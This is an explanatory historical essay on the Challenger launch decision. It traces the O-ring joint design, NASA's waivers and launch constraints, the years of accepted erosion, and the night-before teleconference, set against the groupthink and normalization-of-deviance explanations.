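# The Challenger Launch Decision: Groupthink or Normalization of Deviance

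## The booster joint, the launch approval chain and the two explanations

The space shuttle *Challenger* lifted off from Kennedy Space Center in Florida at 11:38 on the morning of 28 January 1986 and broke apart 73 seconds later. All seven people aboard died, including a schoolteacher. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's solid rocket boosters in Utah, had advised NASA not to launch in the predicted cold. Their managers reversed the advice after a private discussion of about half an hour, and NASA's booster managers accepted the reversal. The next morning, a seal of the type the engineers had worried about failed as the boosters ignited.

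In 1986, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident questioned the main participants and published long excerpts from their testimony. That record has made the launch decision a standard case for people who study how organizations go wrong, who disagree about its cause. Psychologists have attributed the reversal to groupthink, while the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed it to what she called the normalization of deviance. Much of the argument depends on details about a rubber ring and about who had to sign which documents.

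### How the joint sealed

Each booster was a steel tube with walls half an inch thick, packed with solid propellant. Thiokol sent it by rail in four segments to Kennedy Space Center in Florida, where crews stacked the segments upright and closed the three joints between them. Engineers called these field joints. At each one, a tongue (the tang) on the bottom rim of the upper segment slid into a U-shaped slot (the clevis) on the top rim of the lower segment, and pins held the two together.

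Two rubber O-rings sealed the narrow gap between the tang and the inner leg of the clevis, where burning gas at very high pressure would otherwise escape. Each ring was a little over a quarter of an inch thick and ran all the way round the booster. The rings lay in grooves, one behind the other. The primary ring would meet the gas first, and the secondary ring was a backup. Workers packed a heat-resistant putty between the propellant and the rings.

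To seal the joint, the rings needed pressure from the motor as well as the squeeze between two metal surfaces. At ignition, that pressure was supposed to push on the putty, which would drive the air ahead of it and force the primary ring out of its groove and into the gap. Engineers call this pressure actuation. It had to happen very early, because the same pressure also bent the tang and the inner leg of the clevis apart and widened the gap, an effect called joint rotation. Thiokol's designers had expected pressure to close the gap, but tests in 1977 showed the opposite.

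According to the Commission, the gap grew by as much as 0.029 inch (about 0.7 mm) at the primary ring and 0.017 inch at the secondary. It widened fastest between 200 and 300 milliseconds after ignition and stopped widening by about 600. The secondary ring could therefore serve as a backup only briefly. In August 1985 Thiokol told NASA that the secondary ring would seal if needed in the first 170 milliseconds, that sealing was less likely between 170 and 330 milliseconds, and that there was only a slight chance of it from then until 600.

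A jet of hot gas coming through a hole in the putty could eat into a ring that had already sealed, which is called erosion. In blow-by, gas could get past a ring that had not yet sealed, stripping rubber from its edge much faster than erosion did. Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly, who had inspected the damaged rings from earlier flights, described blow-by as a race between the ring sealing and wearing away.

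Cold weather slowed the O-ring's response. As the metal pressing on a compressed O-ring moves away, the ring has to spring back towards its round shape to stay in contact. At 75°F (24°C) the rubber responded five times as fast as at 30°F (−1°C).

Too tight a fit also caused a less obvious problem. Gas can push a ring into the gap only if it first gets behind the ring, on the upstream side of the groove. In the joint that failed on *Challenger*, the gap before ignition probably averaged about 0.004 inch, so narrow that the ring pressed against all three walls of its groove and blocked the gas. A warm ring would have become rounder as the gap opened, making some room for the gas, but a cold one stayed flat.

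After the accident, investigators reproduced these conditions in small test rigs. With a starting gap of 0.004 inch, the rings did not seal at 25°F, sealed unreliably at 40 to 50°F, and sealed consistently without blow-by only at 55°F. With a looser gap of 0.020 inch, they sealed in most instances even at 25°F. The putty could also hold back the pressure that the rings needed to seal. In one test at 75°F it delayed the pressure by 530 milliseconds, and at 20°F similar putty delayed it by 1.9 seconds, until long after the gap would have opened fully. The Commission warned that the rigs did not faithfully copy a full-sized joint, so the exact thresholds are less reliable than the repeated finding that the rings sealed less well in the cold.

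The air temperature at launch was 36°F (2°C), 15 degrees colder than at any earlier launch. The O-rings failed to seal in the lowest field joint of the right booster, where the coldest point was about 28°F. Smoke puffed from that joint within 0.7 seconds of ignition, a flame appeared there at about 58 seconds, and the escaping gas breached the external fuel tank, after which the vehicle broke apart. The Commission blamed a faulty design that was "unacceptably sensitive" to temperature and several other factors, including the dimensions of the parts, their reuse and the way the joint moved under load.

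Cold made the joint more likely to fail, but it did not make failure certain. Other joints on the same flight had similar gaps and temperatures, and nobody knows whether their O-rings were damaged. Even someone with sound reasons for a warning the evening before the launch could only have said that the risk was higher.

### Criticality 1, launch constraints and waivers

On its Critical Items List, NASA graded hardware by the consequences of failure. "Criticality 1R" (R for redundant) meant that the crew or vehicle could be lost if the hardware failed completely, but that it had a backup. "Criticality 1" meant the same consequence with no backup. The field joint entered the list in November 1980 as 1R. On 17 December 1982 Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, which managed the boosters, changed the grade to 1. Its managers had concluded from tests that the secondary ring could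 no longer work as a backup seal once the motor reached about 40 percent of its maximum pressure.

The new grade put the joint in breach of a program rule. Since 1977 NASA had required most shuttle subsystems to be "fail-safe", meaning that the mission could still end safely after one failure. A joint that depended on a single ring did not qualify, so in March 1983 NASA headquarters approved a waiver, a formal decision to fly despite an unmet requirement. According to the Commission's chapter on the history of the joint, several of the managers involved still believed that they had a working backup except where the parts of a joint fit together unusually badly. The Critical Items List contained no such exception, so these managers' belief already differed from the official grade nearly three years before the launch.

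A launch constraint was a separate measure for problems found as the program went on. Under Marshall's 1980 definition, any unresolved problem with hardware graded 1, 1R, 2 or 2R constrained the next launch until engineers had fixed it or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on that flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, placed a constraint on the shuttle in July 1985, after gas had burned past the primary O-ring in a nozzle joint, which was separate from the field joint, and eroded the secondary O-ring. He then waived the constraint for each of the six flights before *Challenger*'s. He did not impose a similar constraint for the field joint.

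The testimony is not very clear about what a constraint required. Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager, told the Commission that, as he understood it, a launch could not proceed until everyone agreed that the problem was under control, though he had not realized that a formal constraint existed in this case. Mulloy said he only had to present the latest damage at the next review and show that it still fell within past experience and that the old reasons for accepting it still held. On that reading, a constraint was more a duty to report than a bar to launching, and the official who imposed it could also lift it. NASA's rules required Mulloy to report constraints to the next level of management, but the two levels above Marshall apparently never learned of this one.

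### The four levels of review

Those levels belonged to the flight readiness review, the chain of certifications by which NASA declared a shuttle fit to fly. It ran upwards, from the people who built the hardware to the official who could order the launch:

- **Level IV.** Each contractor certified in writing that its own hardware was ready.
- **Level III.** NASA's project managers at the field centres reviewed the contractors' certificates. At Marshall they also made a presentation to the centre's director.
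- **Level II.** The shuttle program manager, at Johnson Space Center in Houston, received the endorsements for every part of the shuttle.
- **Level I.** About two weeks before launch, the Associate Administrator for Space Flight, from NASA headquarters, chaired a final conference.

A Mission Management Team took over responsibility 48 hours before launch. It met the day before launch to close any open items, and senior officials encouraged people to report new concerns up to the launch.

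For *Challenger*'s last flight, 51-L, Thiokol signed its certificate on 9 January 1986 and the Level I conference took place on 15 January. The Commission went through all the review papers and found no mention of O-ring trouble. The reviews had followed the written procedure, but officials at each level could review only what those at the level below had chosen to send up, and those at the top had no independent way to notice an omission.

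### Who stood where

Most of the people below took part in the telephone conference on the evening of 27 January, which linked Thiokol's plant in Utah, Marshall in Huntsville, and representatives of both at Kennedy.

| Person | Post | That evening |
|---|---|---|
| Roger Boisjoly | Thiokol engineer, member of its seal task force | Utah |
| Arnold Thompson | Thiokol, supervisor of rocket motor cases | Utah |
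| Robert Ebeling | Thiokol, manager of ignition system and final assembly | Utah |
| Jerald Mason | Thiokol, senior vice president, head of the Utah operations | Utah |
| Calvin Wiggins | Thiokol, vice president, Space Division | Utah |
| Joe Kilminster | Thiokol, vice president, booster programs | Utah |
| Robert Lund | Thiokol, vice president, engineering | Utah |
| Allan McDonald | Thiokol, director of the rocket motor project | Kennedy |
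| Lawrence Mulloy | Marshall, manager of the booster project (Level III) | Kennedy |
| Stanley Reinartz | Marshall, manager of shuttle projects, Mulloy's superior | Kennedy |
| George Hardy | Marshall, deputy director of science and engineering | Huntsville |
| William Lucas | Marshall, director of the centre | Not on the call |
| Arnold Aldrich | Johnson, shuttle program manager (Level II) | Not on the call |
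| Jesse Moore | NASA headquarters, Associate Administrator (Level I) | Not on the call |

People's job titles did not reliably match the side they took. McDonald was a manager and argued for delay. Ebeling managed a department, and he called the engineers together that afternoon when he heard the forecast. Lund is harder to place because he was both a vice president and the head of the engineers. He presented their recommendation against launching, then joined the other three vice presidents in reversing it. Kilminster's signature was the one that counted because he signed Thiokol's flight readiness papers.

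At NASA, Mulloy was supposed to pass concerns about the boosters to Reinartz, Reinartz to Aldrich, and Aldrich to Moore. Lucas directed the Marshall centre, where Mulloy and Reinartz worked, but he was outside this chain. He told the Commission that reporting to Aldrich was not his channel and that he had never done it. A warning could therefore reach Lucas without getting any closer to the people who would decide whether to launch, and he did hear one in outline the evening before the launch. Aldrich and Moore both testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

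### Two explanations

The Commission concluded that the decision was flawed, that Marshall's managers tended to contain serious problems instead of passing them upwards, and that Thiokol's management had changed its position to accommodate a major customer. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, sums up the judgement that both groups of managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, but did not tell senior officials or act promptly. This judgement assigns responsibility but does not explain why experienced people with years of damage reports and a direct warning did not treat the danger as a reason to stop.

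The psychologist Irving Janis used the term "groupthink" for what happens when members of a cohesive group want to agree so strongly that they stop weighing alternatives. According to this explanation of *Challenger*, the managers in the conference wanted to agree so badly that they dismissed the engineers' objection before properly considering it.

Normalization of deviance is Vaughan's term for the process by which an organization comes to treat repeated departures from expected performance as acceptable. In her account, which Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* summarizes, NASA came to regard the O-ring problem as an acceptable risk as engineers kept making repairs and the shuttle kept returning safely. She argues that the warning about cold came with too little data to change that view.

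The two explanations can overlap, since a group may press for agreement around a belief it inherited, but they differ on when the error happened. Groupthink places it in the teleconference that night, while normalization of deviance places it in the years before, so that the people on the call were applying a standard that had long been wrong. A chairman who drew out the objectors and polled the engineers might have saved the shuttle if the fault lay in the meeting, but if it lay in the standard, even a patient, open discussion among the same people could have ended in a launch.

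## How O-ring damage came to be accepted, 1977–1985

Thiokol's designers did not expect hot gas to touch the O-rings. By the end of 1985, gas had eroded or heated O-rings in the field or nozzle joints on 13 of the shuttle's 23 flights, and NASA was still launching. If the fault lay in the standard that people brought to the teleconference, they formed that standard during these years.

The Presidential Commission gathered most of the memos and review charts in its chapter *An Accident Rooted in History*. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of *Power to Explore*, covers the same events but gives more space to Marshall's managers. It argues that the investigators interpreted the record in hindsight and passed over the evidence that had reassured people at the time.

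The table, drawn from the Commission's flight data, lists every flight before the *Challenger* accident on which inspectors found damage in these joints. (NASA numbered its first nine flights and then switched to codes such as 41-B.) Nine other flights had no such damage, and the boosters of STS-4 sank before anyone could inspect them.

| Flight | Launch | Joint temperature | Field joints | Nozzle joints |
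|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2 | Nov 1981 | 70°F | Erosion | None |
| STS-6 | Apr 1983 | 67°F | None | Heating |
| 41-B | Feb 1984 | 57°F | Erosion | Erosion |
| 41-C | Apr 1984 | 63°F | Heating | Erosion |
| 41-D | Aug 1984 | 70°F | Erosion | Erosion, blow-by |
| 51-C | Jan 1985 | 53°F | Erosion, blow-by | Blow-by |
| 51-D | Apr 1985 | 67°F | None | Erosion |
| 51-B | Apr 1985 | 75°F | None | Erosion, blow-by |
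| 51-G | Jun 1985 | 70°F | None | Erosion, blow-by |
| 51-F | Jul 1985 | 81°F | None | Heating |
| 51-I | Aug 1985 | 76°F | None | Erosion |
| 61-A | Oct 1985 | 75°F | Blow-by | Erosion |
| 61-B | Nov 1985 | 76°F | None | Erosion, blow-by |
| 61-C | Jan 1986 | 58°F | Erosion | Erosion, blow-by |

### Ground tests, 1977–1980

In September 1977 Thiokol filled a booster case with water and raised the pressure to about one and a half times that of a firing motor. The case was strong enough, but the joint opened by as much as 0.052 inch (1.3 mm) and the O-rings leaked. Thiokol's engineers blamed the test procedure. The same rings had gone through 20 pressure cycles and leaked only in the last few, so the engineers reasoned that repeated squeezing had cut the rubber, which would not happen in a flight motor that fired once. They thought careful assembly, with thin metal shims to tighten the joint,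 would be enough.

Several engineers at Marshall thought the same test proved the design was bad. Leon Ray wrote in October 1977 that making no change was "unacceptable" and recommended redesigning the tang. He drafted two memos, in January 1978 and January 1979, which his superior John Miller signed. The first warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". In the second, Ray explained that the opening joint could lift the secondary ring off the surface it was supposed to seal. The Commission found no reply to Miller, and Thiokol apparently never received either memo. Ray also took the measurements to two seal manufacturers, who told him the gap was larger than any in their experience.

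Marshall's managers sided with Thiokol mainly because of the company's static firings, which were ground tests of full-sized motors. Seven of these between 1977 and early 1980 produced no leaks, at joint temperatures as low as 40°F. But the firings were less demanding than a launch. According to *The Challenger Accident*, engineers crawled through each assembled test motor and packed extra putty into any holes, which crews did not do when preparing a motor for flight. Marshall's director, William Lucas, also said that his centre had little expertise of its own in solid rockets and so relied on Thiokol.

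Ray did not think anyone had silenced him. He told investigators he could pick up the phone and talk to anybody at Marshall. His colleague Ben Powers recalled that the engineers, after managers had turned them down "over and over", accepted that the design would not change and did what they could with the joint they had.

In 1980 a NASA committee reviewing whether the shuttle was fit to fly asked for full-scale firings at temperatures from 40 to 90°F and a burst test with one O-ring removed. The shuttle program replied that existing tests, and others under way on a lighter case, met the intent of the request, and the committee accepted this. In November the joint went onto the Critical Items List as Criticality 1R, the grade for hardware with a backup. According to the same entry, nobody could verify the backup once the motor passed 40 percent of its maximum pressure. When the Commission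 later asked Arnold Aldrich about that wording, he said he would have called the joint Criticality 1.

### The first erosion and the 1983 waiver

On STS-2, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inch in the lowest field joint of the right booster, the same joint that failed on *Challenger*. No later flight whose boosters NASA recovered had deeper field-joint erosion. Engineers traced the damage to a pencil-wide hole in the putty, blamed humidity during assembly, and expected refrigerating the putty to solve the problem. Marshall notified NASA headquarters but did not raise the damage at the Level I review for the next flight or assign it a number in its problem-tracking system.

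High-pressure tests in 1982 finally persuaded Marshall's managers that Ray had been right about the secondary ring. This led to the change to Criticality 1 that December and the waiver the following March. Howard McIntosh, a Thiokol engineer, wrote the justification for flying with a single effective seal. He relied on leak tests, the static firings and the record of the Air Force's Titan III rocket, whose joints had one O-ring and had never failed.

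The comparison with Titan was weaker than it looked because the insulation of neighbouring segments in a Titan joint pressed together and kept most of the gas away from the ring, while the shuttle's booster had only putty there. McIntosh also cited a test in which the joint had moved by just 0.030 inch, and inferred that the secondary ring would stay seated. He was therefore arguing that the joint had a backup in the same document that justified flying without one, and he later told the Commission that he had thought the joint was already 1R.

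L. Michael Weeks, an official at NASA headquarters, signed the waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the launch of STS-6. Interviews with Aldrich and another Johnson official, Richard Kohrs, indicated that NASA had approved it so that STS-6 could fly. Weeks denied any connection and said people in the program saw the booster as "probably one of the least worrisome things we had". In *The Silent Safety Program*, its chapter on NASA's safety staff, the Commission wrote that most problem reports still listed the joint under its old grade, 1R, and that one tracking system did so even five weeks after the accident.

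### The safety margin

After stacking a booster, workers checked each joint by pumping gas into the space between its two O-rings and watching for a leak. In 1983 NASA changed the joint putty because the manufacturer had stopped making the old kind. The new putty was harder to pack, and it could hold back the test gas by itself, hiding a faulty ring. Engineers therefore raised the test pressure on the field joints from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch (psi), and then to 200 psi starting with flight 41-B. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and when the motor lit, each hole could direct a jet of burning gas at one spot on the primary ring.

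Mulloy and Thiokol's Brian Russell told the Commission that they had understood this. They accepted the holes to be sure the rings sealed. On the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 percent at a test pressure of 50 psi to 56 percent at 100 and 88 percent at 200. The Commission wrote that more than half the flights from 41-B onwards had erosion or blow-by in the field joints, but its own flight data show damage there on only six of the 15 before *Challenger*'s last. That is still a much higher rate than one in the first nine. The test pressure may not have been the only cause, since NASA had also changed the putty, reused more motor cases, stopped inspecting O-rings on site and brought in a new assembly contractor.

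When 41-B came back with erosion in both kinds of joint, Thiokol had a numerical argument ready. Its parts, for a field-joint ring 0.280 inch thick, were these:

| Quantity | Depth |
|---|---|
| Deepest erosion seen in flight (STS-2) | 0.053 inch |
| Deepest erosion that Thiokol calculated to be possible | 0.090 inch |
| Cut at which a test ring still sealed at 3,000 psi | 0.095 inch |
| Deeper cut at which a test ring also sealed | 0.125 inch |

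On 8 March 1984, Mulloy's review at Marshall accepted the argument that the shuttle could fly because the worst possible erosion was shallower than a cut that a ring could survive, so the seal would hold. The Level I review accepted it on 30 March. These decisions replaced the original standard of no erosion with one that allowed erosion below a stated depth.

The size of the margin depended on which two numbers one compared. Mulloy told the Commission that it was a factor of two and a half, roughly 0.125 divided by 0.053. Alton Keel, who was questioning him, pointed out that the 1984 reviews had compared the predicted maximum of 0.090 with the test result of 0.095, which left a margin of 0.005 inch, or about 5.5 percent. Mulloy said the larger figure came from later hot-gas tests, but a ring that sealed with 0.125 inch cut out of it already appears in the 1983 papers for STS-6.

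A bigger problem was that the calculation applied only to a ring that had already sealed. In that case the jet burned the rubber only until gas filled the small space in front of the ring and the flow stopped. If the ring had not sealed, gas kept streaming past it (blow-by), and the calculated damage limit of 0.090 inch did not apply.

It also made no allowance for temperature. It compared erosion depths, but cold affected how fast a ring moved into the gap, so a cold ring with no erosion could still fail to seal.

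George Morefield, chief engineer at United Space Boosters, thought the margin was sufficient but remained uneasy. The day after the March review, he wrote to Mulloy that if gas burned through the primary ring, it would reach the secondary through a single hole too, and he suggested a panel to study the putty. NASA headquarters ordered a formal review of how crews sealed the joints, due by the end of May 1984. Thiokol sent a plan in May, but the final answer took another 15 months.

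### Flight 51-C and the cold

On 24 January 1985, flight 51-C lifted off with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature so far. Gas got past the primary rings in two field joints and both nozzle joints, and for the first time it heated a secondary ring. Roger Boisjoly found the grease between the rings blackened over more than 100 degrees of arc and mixed with products of burnt putty and rubber. He considered this much more serious than earlier erosion because gas had penetrated the primary seal of a field joint.

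Mulloy sent an urgent message asking for a full history of the damage before the next flight, and Thiokol presented it at Marshall on 8 February. Its engineers said that low temperature had made blow-by more likely and that the same could happen on the next flight. They still called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable". Florida had just had the worst temperature change in its history, and they did not expect another. They also took the heated secondary ring as evidence that the joint had a working backup, although NASA had officially decided more than two years earlier that it could not count on one.

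Over the next two weeks the warning about cold disappeared from the briefings. An 18-page briefing to Marshall's Shuttle Projects Office on 12 February still included it. Two days later, the review for the centre's director covered the damage in a single sentence. On 21 February Mulloy showed the Level I review one chart, which called the risk acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy" and did not mention temperature. *The Challenger Accident* attributes the shortening to confidence in the joint rather than concealment. Presentations also routinely got shorter at each higher level of review, because there was more hardware to cover.

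Mulloy disputed that temperature mattered, since damage had occurred on warm days as well as cold ones, but his argument left out the flights without damage. By February 1985, all three flights below 65°F had damage in a field joint, compared with two of the 12 warmer flights. By the time of *Challenger*'s last launch, all four flights below 65°F and three of the 20 warmer ones had such damage. Three cold flights would have been weak evidence, but neither NASA nor Thiokol made the comparison.

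Thiokol's engineers tested the rubber by squeezing a ring between metal plates and then moving the plates apart at about the speed of the opening joint. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still had not regained contact when they stopped the test after ten minutes. A real joint finished opening in about 0.6 seconds, so a secondary ring with no gas pressure to help it could not stay in contact with the metal even at 75°F. Russell sent Marshall these results on 9 August 1985 and said that Thiokol had no reason to expect the primary ring to fail.

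### Flight 51-B and the launch constraint

In June 1985 Thiokol opened a nozzle joint from flight 51-B, which had flown in warm weather in April. The primary ring had eroded to a depth of 0.171 inch and the secondary to 0.032. A February review had projected maximums of 0.070 and 0.004 for this type of joint, so the erosion was more than twice the projection for the primary ring and eight times the projection for the secondary. Engineers concluded that the primary ring had never sealed, a case the margin calculation had left out.

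The engineers blamed the leak check. Crews had tested that joint at 100 psi, and the engineers thought the putty had held the pressure and hidden a ring that could never have sealed. Testing at 200 psi would catch such a ring. This explanation was plausible for one bad seal, but the new test would not prevent erosion, which the higher pressure itself encouraged. The Commission noted that crews had already checked four nozzle joints at 200 psi and that all four had eroded.

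Thiokol also applied its margin test to the secondary ring, the backup. That ring had eroded 0.032 inch, well within the depth at which a cut ring had sealed in the laboratory, so the company told Marshall that the damage need not delay launches. Marshall disagreed and imposed the launch constraint that July, starting with flight 51-F. Mulloy then waived it six times in a row. The Commission found no mention of the constraint or the waivers in the briefing papers for any flight readiness review. At the Level I review on 2 July, Marshall had described the damage and presented the higher test pressure as the remedy, and the matter was closed.

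Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why he had not imposed a constraint on the field joint too. She suggested that if the analysis had failed for one joint, it was suspect for the other. He answered that crews already checked the field joints at 200 psi and so knew that the rings could seal. The Commission calculated that a similar error in the field joint analysis would mean erosion of 0.225 inch, far deeper than any cut in Thiokol's tests. In a 1988 interview, Mulloy said that if there had been a "fatal error", it was accepting a destroyed primary ring and a damaged secondary as fit to fly.

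### Boisjoly's memo, the headquarters briefing and the task force

On 31 July 1985 Boisjoly sent a memo to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering. He wrote that the policy of flying "without fear of failure" while studying improvements was a mistake (the memo is reproduced in the Online Ethics Center's *Supporting Materials*). If what had happened in the nozzle joint happened in a field joint, he wrote, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, because the secondary ring could not follow the metal as the joint opened. Failure would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". Thiokol had formed an unofficial team on 19 July, but Boisjoly called it "essentially nonexistent" and asked for a full-time team with official authority.

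Boisjoly's memo, which his manager countersigned, did not mention temperature or ask Thiokol to stop the flights. In a memo of 22 August, Arnold Thompson called the problem "acute" but also assumed that flights would continue. He proposed using thicker rings and shims in the meantime, which would nearly double the squeeze on the O-rings in his worked example.

Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on 19 August, between the two memos. They reported erosion in five of 111 primary rings in field joints and 12 of 47 in nozzle joints, and called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical". Their computer model, ORING, predicted that a burn-through was improbable. The model was based on flights and tests in which no seal had failed completely, so it provided little evidence about how such a failure might begin. Thiokol and Marshall concluded that it was safe to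 keep flying if the joints were clean, had enough squeeze and passed the leak check at 200 psi, while work on a fix continued at an "accelerated pace".

According to *The Challenger Accident*, Marshall had evidently told Thiokol to remove from the conclusions of the headquarters briefing a sentence saying that lower temperatures made the sealing problem worse. The rest of the briefing was thorough, and the Commission judged it detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight. It is therefore hard to blame the failure to stop flights entirely on information being withheld from headquarters.

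Lund announced a task force the next day, with five full-time engineers from a company of 2,500. By the end of August, Thiokol had 63 design ideas on paper, and Marshall had already ordered 72 new case segments with a metal lip to stop the joint from opening. But NASA did not plan to introduce the long-term changes for another 27 months. To get extra money for faster work, Thiokol would have had to submit a change request that amounted to admitting its design had failed.

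Robert Ebeling began his report of 1 October with "HELP!" and complained that the task force was "constantly being delayed by every possible means". He came to believe that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint, and he said so to other members of the team. When asked whether he had voiced this concern, he told the Commission, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." Marshall's booster managers later said that nobody at Thiokol had told them the flights were unsafe.

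### How erosion stopped being an anomaly

The Commission used "anomaly" to mean an unexpected event or an unexplained departure from past experience. Erosion no longer fitted that description once it was part of past experience. Mulloy later said that because NASA had accepted and expected the risk of erosion, "it was no longer considered an anomaly to be resolved before the next flight".

The change showed in what Mulloy told the Level I reviews. In September 1985 Marshall described two cases of nozzle erosion as "within experience base". The sources disagree about 61-A, which had blow-by in two field joints. The Commission says the next Level I review did not mention it, while *The Challenger Accident* reports that Mulloy called it "within previously accepted experience". After 61-B, which had erosion in both nozzle joints, his entry was "No 61-B Flight Anomalies". He made the same entry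 for 61-C on 15 January 1986, at the review that certified *Challenger*. The 61-C entry is weaker evidence, since 61-C had launched only three days earlier and inspectors may not yet have opened its joints.

The Level I reviews thus stopped giving senior officials a running count that might have shown them damage was becoming more common. Headquarters had another source, because its Propulsion Division, according to *The Challenger Accident*, had held monthly reviews of the joints since March 1984. Houston received less information. Until 1983 Marshall had to report all problems and trends with flight-critical hardware to the Level II office in Houston. That year Level II cut the requirement to problems with shared hardware and with the connections between parts of the shuttle, to simplify reporting for a vehicle that NASA now called operational. In 1984 and 1985 a single copy of Marshall's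 monthly problem list went to Houston, to an engineer in flight control. Marshall did not report the launch constraint to Houston either.

In December 1985, Marshall's problem-tracking system still listed the O-ring damage, but the centre's director of engineering wanted old items removed. Russell drew up 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problems, although Thiokol was still looking for a fix. When the Commission asked him why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Allan McDonald, who argued against the launch seven weeks later, sent Marshall the formal request to close the problems.

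Mulloy and Lawrence Wear, Marshall's rocket motor manager, said that they had rejected the request and that the staff who ran the system had closed the problems by mistake. They said this was why nobody raised the constraint during *Challenger*'s reviews. The dates fit this account only loosely. The system recorded Thiokol's request on 18 December, but the entry "problem is considered closed" dates from 23 January 1986, eight days after the Level I review and five days before the launch.

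## How the no-launch recommendation was reversed, 27–28 January 1986

Nobody recorded the telephone conference in which Thiokol first opposed the launch and then supported it. Mulloy said that NASA did not tape such calls, and Thiokol's managers worked out their timetable afterwards by asking participants. The record is therefore mostly what people remembered and told the Presidential Commission from February 1986 onwards, when they already knew the outcome. They agree on the order of events but often disagree about what a remark meant. *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, the Commission's chapter on the decision, prints the main accounts side by side. Times below are Eastern, two hours ahead of Utah.

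### The afternoon

At 12:36 p.m. on 27 January, NASA called off that day's launch attempt because of crosswinds. Its managers then asked every project whether anything would prevent a launch at 9:38 the next morning. Mulloy's staff checked the two booster systems that had their own low-temperature limits, the recovery batteries and the fuel modules for steering, and found no problem. The O-rings had no such limit, so nobody checked them at this stage.

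The calls that led to the warning began at about 1 p.m., when Lawrence Wear, a Marshall manager, asked Boyd Brinton, a Thiokol engineering manager, whether the company was worried about the cold and what it had concluded about cold after flight 51-C. Brinton telephoned Utah, and at about 2:30 Robert Ebeling called the engineers together. They had heard a forecast low of 18°F, and they discussed the rubber tests and the blow-by on 51-C for an hour. Ebeling recalled that they were "very adamant", because the forecast was far below anything in their data.

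The Mission Management Team had met at 2 p.m., with Moore, Aldrich, Lucas and Mulloy present. They discussed ice, drains and fire hoses on the launch pad, but nobody mentioned O-rings. The members agreed to call if a problem came up later.

Ebeling reached Allan McDonald in Florida at about 4 p.m. McDonald obtained a newer forecast, 22°F at dawn and 26°F at launch time, and asked that Lund take charge in Utah. He wanted the engineers to give the lowest temperature at which they would launch and explain why. He told the Commission he had asked for "an engineering decision, not a program management decision". He could not reach Mulloy, so he had Marshall's resident manager at Kennedy, Cecil Houston, arrange a conference.

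A first, smaller call took place at 5:45 p.m. Mulloy and McDonald were not on it, and there were no charts. Judson Lovingood, Reinartz's deputy, understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay, but Reinartz heard only questions that the right people needed to look into. The Commission's chronology records an opinion that NASA should wait until noon or the afternoon, but Jerald Mason, who was not on the call, testified that Thiokol had not yet reached a conclusion.

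At 6:30 Lovingood told Reinartz by telephone that they should not launch if Thiokol persisted. He had already proposed that Lucas join the next call, and he now suggested warning Aldrich, the Level II manager in Houston. Half an hour later Reinartz and Mulloy went to Lucas's motel room and described the concern, but Reinartz did not recall passing on the proposal that Lucas take part. Reinartz did not call Aldrich, and he confirmed to the Commission that he was the person who had decided not to take the matter to Level II.

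### The advice not to launch below 53°F

The main conference began at about 8:45 p.m., half an hour late, because Thiokol's people were still writing and faxing charts. The Commission listed 34 participants: 14 in Utah, 15 in Huntsville and five at Kennedy. None came from Johnson or NASA headquarters. Lund's page of conclusions arrived after the discussion had started. Mulloy told the Commission on 26 February that Marshall's managers had therefore begun arguing over the data before they had seen Thiokol's recommendation.

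Roger Boisjoly presented the central argument. His first chart, unchanged from the August 1985 briefing at headquarters, showed that the secondary ring could be relied on to seal only in about the first 170 milliseconds after ignition. His second chart, handwritten, added the effects of cold. The rubber would be harder and less tightly squeezed, and the grease thicker, so the primary ring would take longer to move across its groove and seal. If the delay was long enough, gas might get past the primary ring when the secondary could no longer stop it. He compared sealing the joint with hardened rubber to plugging a crack with a brick instead of a sponge.

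Someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern about the cold. He could not, and said only that it was "away from goodness" in the existing data. Someone else noted that flight 61-A had also had blow-by, at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that he had inspected the joints from both flights himself. The grease from 51-C was jet black, while 61-A had less soot, and it was not as dark. He and Arnold Thompson had been trying since October to get more data on how the O-ring rubber recovered its shape in the cold.

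Thiokol's own charts also included evidence against the no-launch recommendation. In two small-scale tests at 30°F, cold gas had not leaked past an O-ring, although the test rig had a fixed gap and could not reproduce the opening of a real joint. Full-sized motors had fired on the ground in air as cold as 36°F without erosion or blow-by. McDonald argued that those firings proved little because workers had patched the putty and kept the motors in a building heated to at least 70°F until about six hours before ignition.

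Lund then recommended not launching unless the O-rings were at least 53°F, their temperature on flight 51-C. The engineers had not calculated the temperature at which the joint would fail, and they did not know how far below 53°F they could safely go. This made the number easy to attack, since 51-C also had the worst blow-by. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, later questioned whether even 53°F was safe. But the advice to stay within the range of temperatures already flown did not depend on 53°F being a physical threshold.

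### The challenge from Marshall

Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, who normally gave him Thiokol's recommendations, what he advised. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch over his engineers' objections. Mulloy then gave his own reading of the data. NASA had accepted since 1982 that the joint might have only one working seal. Mulloy argued that it would still have one if cold slowed the primary ring, because the secondary was already on the correct side of its groove and would seal before the joint opened.

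This reversed the roles of the two rings. NASA had accepted the risk on the understanding that the primary ring had to work, because nobody could count on the secondary throughout ignition. When Sally Ride pressed Mulloy on this at the Commission's 14 February session, he answered that he had based his judgement on the engineering data, not on the Critical Items List. According to Mason, nobody mentioned the joint's Criticality 1 grade on the night of the launch decision.

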